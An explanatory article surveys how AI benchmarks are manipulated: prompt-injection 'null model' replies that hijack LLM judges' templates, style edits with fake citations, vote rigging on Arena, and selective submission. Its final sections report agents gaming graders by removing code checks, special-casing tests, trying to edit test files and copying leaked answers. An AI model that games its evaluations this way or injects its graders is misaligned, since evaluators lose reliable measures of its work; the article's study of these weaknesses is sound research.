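Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured it in judges from the Gemma, Yi, Llama and Qwen families, using a score on which zero means no preference for the judge's own family. The score was 0.211 on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. It was about a third of that across all pairs, because 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers were swapped and so cancelled out. An evaluator who swaps positions can therefore underestimate self-preference.

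One remedy is to use judges from several model families, so that no single developer's models decide the result. This works less well if the judges have learned the same preferences, for example because developers trained one on another's output.

### A constant reply with a top score

Biases like these distort scores even when nobody tries to exploit them. Zheng and colleagues tested how much someone could raise a score by exploiting the biases deliberately. They built "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. A person would never prefer such a reply to a real answer, so its win rate should be zero.

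The first attempt to fool the judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, used persuasive replies written by ChatGPT that claimed to be excellent or asked for a high rating. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

A different approach worked much better. An LLM judge receives the instructions, the question and both answers as one text, divided by headings and labels. The group wrote a reply that imitated those headings and labels. It contained an instruction to disregard the real answers, then a fake question that asked for no output, followed by two empty answers. If the judge took the fake comparison for the real one, it was comparing two identical answers and tended to choose the first. The group had labelled the fake answers so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. They also designed the reply to work when the evaluator swapped the positions, so this standard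 defence against position bias did not stop the attack.

This handwritten reply achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. To improve it, the group added a string of text at the beginning and refined it by random search. A program made small random changes to the string, measured how likely GPT-4 was to choose the reply, and kept the changes that helped. The final results were better than those of the leading verified models at the time:

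| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, ordinary win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction made the cheating more effective. It treated the null model's short reply as a disadvantage and raised the model's win rate by almost ten points to compensate.

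The group developed the attack without using any test questions. For AlpacaEval 2.0, they ran the random search on ten instructions from a public dataset. The reply worked on the 805 test instructions because it attacked the judging template, which is the same for every question. Keeping the questions secret therefore wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Keeping the template secret may not help much either. The group tested this with Llama 3 8B as the judge, assuming that a benchmark's operator would publish only reworded versions of the template. A reply they developed on four such versions had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% on the original.

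They also tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. They set the threshold just high enough for all the reference model's answers to pass. The handwritten reply, which had a 76.8% win rate, also passed.

Anyone who looked at the submission would notice 805 identical replies. But a cheat can attach the same kind of text to real answers, which also produced win rates above 90% in tests with Llama 3 judges. Newer judges are still somewhat susceptible. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) used the null-model attack as a baseline against five of them, and the attack raised scores by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the judge.

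### Edits that exploit a judge's preferences

Yang and colleagues mainly study an attack that is much harder to notice. Their program, BITE, starts with an ordinary answer and changes its presentation until the judge gives it a higher score. It chooses from eight edits, such as lengthening the answer, making it more cheerful, adding an emoji, or adding bold type and headings. A small language model carries out each edit. BITE needs only the scores the judge returns, not access to its internals.

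BITE treats the choice of edit as a contextual bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. At each step, it estimates how much each edit would raise the current answer's score, adds a bonus for edits whose effect is still uncertain, and chooses the edit with the highest total. It then updates its estimates from the judge's response. It keeps the three best versions of the answer and stops after 25 rounds.

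BITE raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. It worked even on factual questions, where presentation should matter least, adding at least a point for 96.0% of the answers to such questions in AlpacaEval. Asking a model to rewrite the answer for clarity over the same 25 rounds did so for 78.3%, so repeated attempts and clearer writing can't account for the whole effect. Choosing among the eight edits at random succeeded 94.8% of the time, so learning which edits to use contributed relatively little of the gain.

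One of these edits adds an invented book citation, and another may add a false claim that 80% of earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks, so not all of them are purely stylistic. GPT-5 rated how well each type of edit preserved meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, giving lengthening 1.000 and the fake citation 0.717. Some of BITE's success may therefore have come from misleading the judge about facts.

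All five judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers and answers with italics, but special characters helped with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 and hurt with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Answers tuned to one judge often failed to score higher with another, so a developer who knows which judge a benchmark uses has an advantage.

Yang and colleagues also tried style control, a correction that a chatbot leaderboard uses for human votes. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's score from features such as length, headings and bold type, then subtracted the part of the score these features explained. This hardly changed the results. On AlpacaEval, the average score of the manipulated answers went from 8.55 to 8.57. A more flexible regression with 18 features did no better.

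Having another model rewrite every answer in a plain style worked much better. It lowered the average score for manipulated answers to 6.67, close to the 6.29 for rewritten originals. But rewriting takes extra computation, can introduce errors, and removes formatting that may have helped the reader. Randomly switching between three versions of the judge's prompt reduced BITE's gain by 43%.

### What a reference answer can fix

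When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can give the judge that answer to compare responses against, as in answer matching. Presentation then has less influence on the verdict.

Judges can be fooled even at this narrower task. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes work by Zhao and colleagues on judges that check answers during reinforcement learning. Some judges accepted a lone punctuation mark, or a phrase that only announces a solution, as a correct answer in up to 80% to 90% of cases, apparently because they solved the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. During training, one model began to produce almost nothing but these empty answers, without having been shown them. Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the errors by training dedicated judges on empty answers labelled as wrong.

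A reference answer is also of limited use for open-ended questions. Evaluators can write a detailed rubric instead, but whoever writes it has considerable influence over the grades. The survey also covers work by Ding and colleagues, who made small changes to a judge's rubrics. The changes did not affect the judge's results on standard validation tests, but they lowered its accuracy on the targeted tasks by up to 27.9%. Independent reviewers rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals.

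### Prompt wording, filters and panels

RobustJudge is a framework for testing many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise an early version that covered 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 models. They report that changing only the judge's prompt template could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the revised paper on the framework, expands it to 8 defences and 13 models and reports even larger differences for individual attacks. In one test, each judge compared a good translation with a deliberately poor one that contained text making the judging task appear already finished. Mistral 7B failed to choose the good translation 37.5% of the time with a plain template and 96.3% of the time with Arena-Hard's template. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard's template was the safest, with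 a failure rate of 0%, compared with 6.7% for the plain template and 73.3% for one from Google. These rates include any comparisons that the judge would have got wrong without an attack. No existing template was best for every judge, so evaluators need to test the exact combination of judge and template they plan to use.

Li and colleagues found that the defences either missed many attacks or interfered with normal grading. Breaking the text into unusual pieces before judging reduced the attacks' success rate to 16.8%, but preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal performance. Using another language model to detect attacks reduced the success rate to 27.3%, but that model rejected a third of honest answers. Clearly marking where the submitted answer begins and ends made almost no difference.

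A panel of judges forces an attacker to fool several models at once, and BITE's poor transfer between judges suggests this should be difficult. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against three judges, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Combined single-judge defences still let through 42.1% of attacks. But seven judges cost roughly seven times as much as one, and a panel offers little protection if its members make the same mistakes.

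An evaluator should also not let anyone argue with the judge after its verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), two GPT-4o judges reversed 49% of their decisions when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. In a second test, the messages argued for an answer chosen without regard to the original verdict. The judges still changed their decisions 19.4% of the time, but they moved towards the recommended answer no more than after a neutral request to reconsider. The messages seem to have made the verdicts less stable without reliably moving them towards a particular answer. In most benchmarks the judge gives its verdict only once, which avoids the problem.

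### When judges measure safety

Safety researchers use LLM judges to decide whether an attack has made a model comply with a harmful request. The reported attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds a harmful response. If the judge wrongly flags harmless text, this rate can be high even for an attack that doesn't work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests, four models and five ways of making the requests. People rated 6,642 responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged every one of these responses, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

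The researchers then compared four other safety judges with the human ratings, using a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The sample left out responses that StrongREJECT had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, so it consisted of cases on which at least one judge was likely to be wrong. The judges may therefore be better at recognising ordinary refusals than this result suggests.

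A judge's false alarms matter because some attacks produce them in large numbers. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. It counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful, so even a low rate of false alarms will eventually produce a "success". To correct for this, researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least.

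A panel would not have solved this problem, because for several types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, and concentrating on requests whose responses are easier to judge. The second suggestion makes the measurement more reliable but may leave out subtle harms. Correcting for precision removes false alarms but can't add back harmful responses that the judge missed.

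### Correcting a judge with human checks

Human spot checks can correct a judge's average in both directions, provided that people check a random sample of all its verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) cites several recent methods that combine many automatic verdicts with a small number of human ones to estimate win rates. The simplest version adds the average human correction to the judge's result:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the checked items

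Suppose a judge gives a model 7,000 wins in 10,000 comparisons. People check a random 500, changing 60 of the judge's wins to losses and 20 of its losses to wins. The judge therefore overcounted wins by 40 in 500, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62%. The standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 using the 500 human verdicts alone. The reduction is modest because the judge was wrong in 16% of the checked comparisons, and with a much worse judge there would be no reduction.

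The correction applies only to the kind of answers that people checked. If a new model exploits a weakness that earlier models did not, the old correction will be too small, so evaluators need a new sample of human-checked answers for each model and, in safety tests, for each attack. The method also treats human verdicts as the truth, although annotators often disagree and share some of the judges' preferences, such as for longer answers.

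## Selective submission, vote manipulation and ranking rules

Chatbot Arena, the best-known chatbot leaderboard, uses human votes instead of an LLM judge. It opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better response or declare a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote them. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test set to leak. But a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score, and anyone can vote dishonestly.

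### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their win rates would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports. It gives each model a rating *r* and assumes that only the difference in ratings matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

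The numbers 10 and 400 come from chess ratings and only set the scale. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

A program finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. If model A usually beats model B, and B usually beats model C, A gets a higher rating than C even if A and C have never been compared. Since the program fits all the ratings together, a vote between B and C can also change A's rank.

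The method assumes that the battles are an unbiased sample, that a chain of battles connects every pair of models, and that the models rank in the same order on all prompts. The last assumption is only roughly true. A model can be excellent in Russian and poor at programming, so its rating depends on what visitors ask.

Ratings also contain random error, especially when a model has few votes. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's place. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. For example, a model in fifth place could really be second if only one of the four models ahead of it has an interval entirely above its own.

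### Publishing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about 2 million battles between 243 models and found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten versions between January and March 2025, while no academic group tested any in that period.

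Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will appear about 20 points better than it is. Most of this advantage comes from the first few versions, since two would give about 6 points, ten about 15, and fifty about 22.

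Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked for the model developer Cohere, also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from the noise.

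The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points if each version gets 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is plausible for equally good versions.

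If the versions really differ, the developer gains more, but part of the gain is genuine because voters prefer the chosen version. LMArena sees helping developers find that version as one of the purposes of testing. Testing several versions still gives the developer an advantage over a competitor who enters only one.

New votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the chosen version had 1,200 votes during testing and receives another 1,200 after its release, the expected exaggeration falls from 20 points to 10. More votes can't help if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators then added the publicly available version as a separate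 entry.

### An advantage from Arena's prompts

Developers who run their own models can also collect the prompts that Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason is that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience.

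Old prompts are useful because many recur. The researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from such data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training examples. They used an LLM judge to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena.

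| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that the experiment involved no human votes and therefore doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

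They interpret the flat MMLU score as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. That may be partly right, but a model could also become more helpful in ordinary conversation without answering more of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly. A test with human users and prompts from outside Arena would have separated these explanations better.

### What Arena changed

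Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions but still lets developers choose which version to release. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every developer to test several versions before release if Arena has the capacity. The developer receives the scores privately and may withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time, but the policy does neither.

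Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before the release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes the entry. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Arena still gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

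Singh and colleagues also complained about models that Arena had stopped showing. They counted 205, although the official list had only 47. A retired model keeps its old votes while the prompts change, which can affect its own ranking and those of other models. In one simulation, the prompts switched from one type to another partway through. Retiring one of four models before the switch produced a different ranking from keeping all four.

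Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has also given more weight to less frequent battles since July 2025. This weighting corrects for how often models appeared, but it can't show how a retired model would have answered newer kinds of prompts.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Someone who wants to rig the votes first has to find out which models wrote the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time. Arena discards votes when an answer names the model, so they also sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained simple classifiers on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most target models with more than 95%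 accuracy.

The group then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise didn't vote. The attacker needed 3,127 votes to raise a model from fifth place to first, and 381 to raise one from 129th to 125th. But the target appeared in only a small share of battles, so the attacker had to start about 206,000 battles in the first case and 24,000 in the second.

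*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) made the attack more efficient by also rigging battles that don't include the target model. The attacker identifies both models in a battle, calculates how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model just above it, and casts the vote that helps the target most. With 20,000 rigged votes, this raised the targets by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only the targets' own battles. In another test, it raised a model by at least five places even though that model appeared in none of the new battles.

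These results assume that the attacker always identifies the models correctly. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, the average gain was about five places for an attacker with access to past votes and three for one who knew only the public ratings.

A simpler rule also works. The attacker votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models, which lowers strong models ranked above the target. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 rigged votes raised some models by as many as 15 places and could bring any one of 15 models into the top five. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

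The number of votes needed to rig a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the number it already has. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in this experiment would take about 500,000 there. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for programming and web search, have vote counts much closer to the experiment's. All three groups used simulations and did not manipulate the live rankings. When Huang and colleagues published their work in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard.

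### Making rigged votes expensive

An operator can't recognise every dishonest vote, but it can make rigging expensive. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack that needs *N* actions as

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the classifier

where *m* is the number of actions allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440 in their experiment. If the site requires a login and limits each account to 50 battles, an attack that needs 206,000 battles requires 4,120 accounts. Linking accounts to phone numbers makes each one more expensive, and asking visitors to solve a puzzle before voting makes each action more expensive.

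The group also suggested rejecting repeated prompts, so that an attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. But an attacker may not need a new classifier each time, because the one that Min and colleagues trained worked well enough on prompts it had not seen.

The operator can also estimate how honest visitors would vote and flag accounts whose votes are very unlikely under that estimate. This catches an attacker who votes at random in battles without the target model, but an attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing slightly altered ratings, so that an attacker who followed them would stand out. Larger alterations make the attacker easier to catch but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

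Min and colleagues found similar limits. Temporarily blocking users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. But with about 20% honest votes, their more efficient attack avoided most detection and lost less than 15% of its effect.

They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing ratings. The efficient attacks still raised a model six or seven places, even under a strict filter that threw out any vote against a model with more than a 70% expected chance of winning. Such a filter would also discard many honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer, and could keep an underrated model from rising.

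Arena already uses several of these defences. According to its changelog, limiting repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes, and fewer than 4% of votes come from conversations in which the user tried to identify a model. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Someone can also shift the ranking while voting honestly, by choosing prompts that suit a particular model. They don't need to know which models are answering. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model did best compared with its competitors, then added as many as 10,000 existing battles in that language. Hungarian prompts raised one Reka model from 33rd place to 18th, and Croatian prompts raised a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 extra prompts moved some models.

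An operator would probably notice a large number of Hungarian prompts. But when the researchers chose prompts by features such as creativity, complexity or the need for mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places. A better defence might be to sort prompts into categories with fixed weights, so that extra prompts in one category don't increase its influence. The operator would then have to choose the categories and their weights.

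A developer may also gain by entering additional models. This works because Bradley-Terry ratings behave like the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose one voter prefers model A to B and another prefers B to A. A and B tie with one point each. A's developer then enters model C. The first voter ranks the models A, C, B, and the second ranks them B, A, C. A now has three points and B has two, although neither voter has changed their mind about A and B.

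In the experiment, adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised one target from 19th place to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Under its current policy, Arena lists only generally available models from their original developers, which should make this harder.

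Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the ranking method, based on a version of the Borda count that Nauru uses in elections. First place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, so the order of the lower-ranked candidates matters less. Adapting this to Arena's ratings reduced the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the method limits the most extreme manipulation but doesn't prevent small gains.

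### Style control

Honest voters can also reward presentation more than substance, as LLM judges do. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to separate the two. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. On the logarithmic scale that the calculation uses, the model is

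log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each *w* is the effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates these effects and the models' strengths together. The adjusted rating predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

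Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can penalise useful detail along with padding. It also doesn't stop a developer from training a model to flatter users or sound more confident.

Correcting for length does not prevent vote rigging either. When Min and colleagues attacked a version of the leaderboard with this correction, models still rose by about four places on average. Vicuna 7B gained up to 13 places, compared with nine on the ordinary leaderboard. Min and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do better still by choosing prompts that produce answers of similar length, which would give the rigged votes more influence.

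The effects of style also vary by task. Arena stopped using style control by default on its web search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it found two more biases in battles that began as ordinary conversations with one model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way it corrects for style.

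### Learning a hidden test from its scores

A test with fixed answers has no votes to rig, and its organizers can hide the questions. But participants can still learn something about the answers from each published score, and with enough submissions they can get a good score without any skill.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no items, and a participant submits 400 sets of random answers. The scores will cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 200 sets will score above 50% by luck, averaging 51.3%.

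The participant now combines them by taking the majority answer for each item. The small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 64%. On new questions, the same method would score 50%. In general, if *k* is the number of random submissions and *n* the number of items, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(*k*/(π*n*)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. A participant can do even better by reversing the answers in the sets that scored below half and including those too, which raises the result to about 69%.

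A team that tries hundreds of small changes to its model and keeps whatever raises the score is doing something similar to submitting random answers. Some of the changes help only because they happen to suit the items in this test.

### The Ladder

Competition organisers have often responded by limiting how many times people can submit or by rounding the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe these as poorly understood rules of thumb and propose an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. The organiser first chooses a step size, η. For each new submission, the algorithm does the following:

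1. It scores the submission on the hidden test and compares the result with the participant's current published score.
2. If the new score is better by more than η, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, it shows the participant the old score again.

In the example with random answers, suppose η is 5 percentage points. The first submission will probably get a published score of 50%, and the chance that any of the other 399 will score above 55% is about one in four. If none does, the participant sees "50%" every time and can't tell which sets of answers scored above half, and so can't choose which ones to include in the majority vote.

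The guarantee concerns the accuracy of the participant's best submission so far, measured on the whole population of possible questions. With a suitable η, the published score is very likely to stay within an error of order

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

of that accuracy, even if the participant uses all the earlier feedback to design each new submission. The number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside the logarithm, so making many more of them increases the possible error very little.

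However, the error shrinks slowly as the test grows. Halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for an ordinary estimate from a single submission. For a test with 1,000 items, 1/*n*^(1/3) is 10 percentage points before the logarithm makes it larger, so the guarantee is of little use for small tests. The Ladder may still work much better in practice than the guarantee implies. Blum and Hardt report that it withstood practical attacks and gave useful results on real submissions to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

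Participants also can't tell a real improvement smaller than the step size η from a failed attempt, because neither changes their score. A larger η gives more protection but hides more real improvements.

A participant with several accounts gets separate feedback on each, which weakens the algorithm's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts. With ten accounts, the test would need about ten times as many items for the same protection. An organiser therefore has to verify identities here too, as Arena does to prevent vote rigging.

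### Ranking rules and the cost of training on the test

Hiding small changes in the score doesn't help against a developer who trains on the test tasks. But if a benchmark combines many tasks, the ranking rule affects how many of them the developer must train on to reach first place. Gordienko and colleagues study this by treating a benchmark as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task is like bribing that voter to put one model first.

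For example, suppose the leading model scores 70% on each of ten tasks and another scores 60%. The second model's developer trains it on three of the tasks and raises its score on each to 100%. Its average is now 72%, so it ranks first by arithmetic mean. If the benchmark instead counts the tasks on which each model beats the other, the original leader still wins by seven to three. The developer would have to train on six tasks to win under this rule.

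Mean win rate extends this to many models. It is the share of models that a given model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Without ties, it gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues proved that, under both rules, deciding whether a developer can reach first place within a given budget is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

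NP-hardness provides little practical protection. It concerns the most difficult cases as the number of tasks and models grows, and real benchmarks are small. A benchmark with 24 tasks has only about 17 million selections, which a computer can check one by one. The researchers found the smallest selection for thousands of models with standard software. A developer could also use an approximate method and train on a few more tasks than necessary.

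The number of tasks needed is therefore a more useful measure. The group calculated it for every model on MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 difficult reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median share of tasks that a model would need to train on to reach first place.

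| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Mean win rate was the hardest ranking rule to manipulate on both benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a typical model would need to train on 22 of the 24 tasks under mean win rate, compared with 13 under the arithmetic mean. Training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect.

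The medians include many weak models that have little chance of winning. A model already near the top needs far fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer under the arithmetic mean, compared with 5% under mean win rate. That is a difference between about three models and one, which is too small a sample to show how well mean win rate protects against manipulation by strong competitors. Assuming that training produces perfect scores also makes manipulation look easier than it usually is, since training on leaked items may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

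With mean win rate, as with Arena's ratings, adding or removing a model can also change the order of the others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models, moved from mean win rate to mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025. The change prevents manipulation through extra models but makes it easier to win by training on a few tasks.

Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first does at least as well as the second on at least half of the tasks. Other models can't affect that comparison. But the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so that no model is clearly first. In both benchmarks, one model beat every other, so there was no cycle at the top.

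## Finding answers or altering the score during the test

Many current benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or a command line to work through a task in many steps. With these tools, an agent can find a benchmark's answers during the test instead of learning them in training.

This kind of contamination can affect one run of a benchmark and not another. One evaluator may test a model without web access and get a clean score, while another tests the same model on the same items with web access and gets an inflated one. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's author can't rule this out in advance, so whoever runs the test has to check for it. Of the 21 documents they reviewed about evaluations in which the model could reach outside information, only one fully reported how the evaluator had dealt with the risk.

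### Copying the answer and fooling the grader

Hamin and Edelman distinguish between solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Looking up "C" for the gas question is solution contamination, and making the grader accept "B" is grader gaming. Blocking the web would prevent only the lookup, and a better grader would prevent only the gaming.

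The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents both looking up answers and gaming the scoring in its own logs. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks by looking up newer versions of the software it was meant to repair, which already contained the fix. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, requires agents to exploit a particular software flaw. In 4.8% of the logs, an agent produced the required effect by other means, such as overloading a server until it stopped responding.

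In these cases the graders worked as programmed but checked too little. Some agents also tried to tamper with the grading by editing the test files. This never worked, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

### Answers on the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of the questions, each agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. HLE's creators restrict access to the original, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. In some logs, the agent discarded its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found.

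When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the overall benchmark score by at most about half a point. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Limiting the search to pages older than the benchmark also lowered HLE scores, but this may have removed useful pages along with leaked answers.

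Agents find leaked answers far more often for old and popular tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. The agent found pages that revealed the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, which come from medical entrance exams and appear on many revision sites. It answered most of these questions correctly, including 97.5% of those in the largest group. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark.

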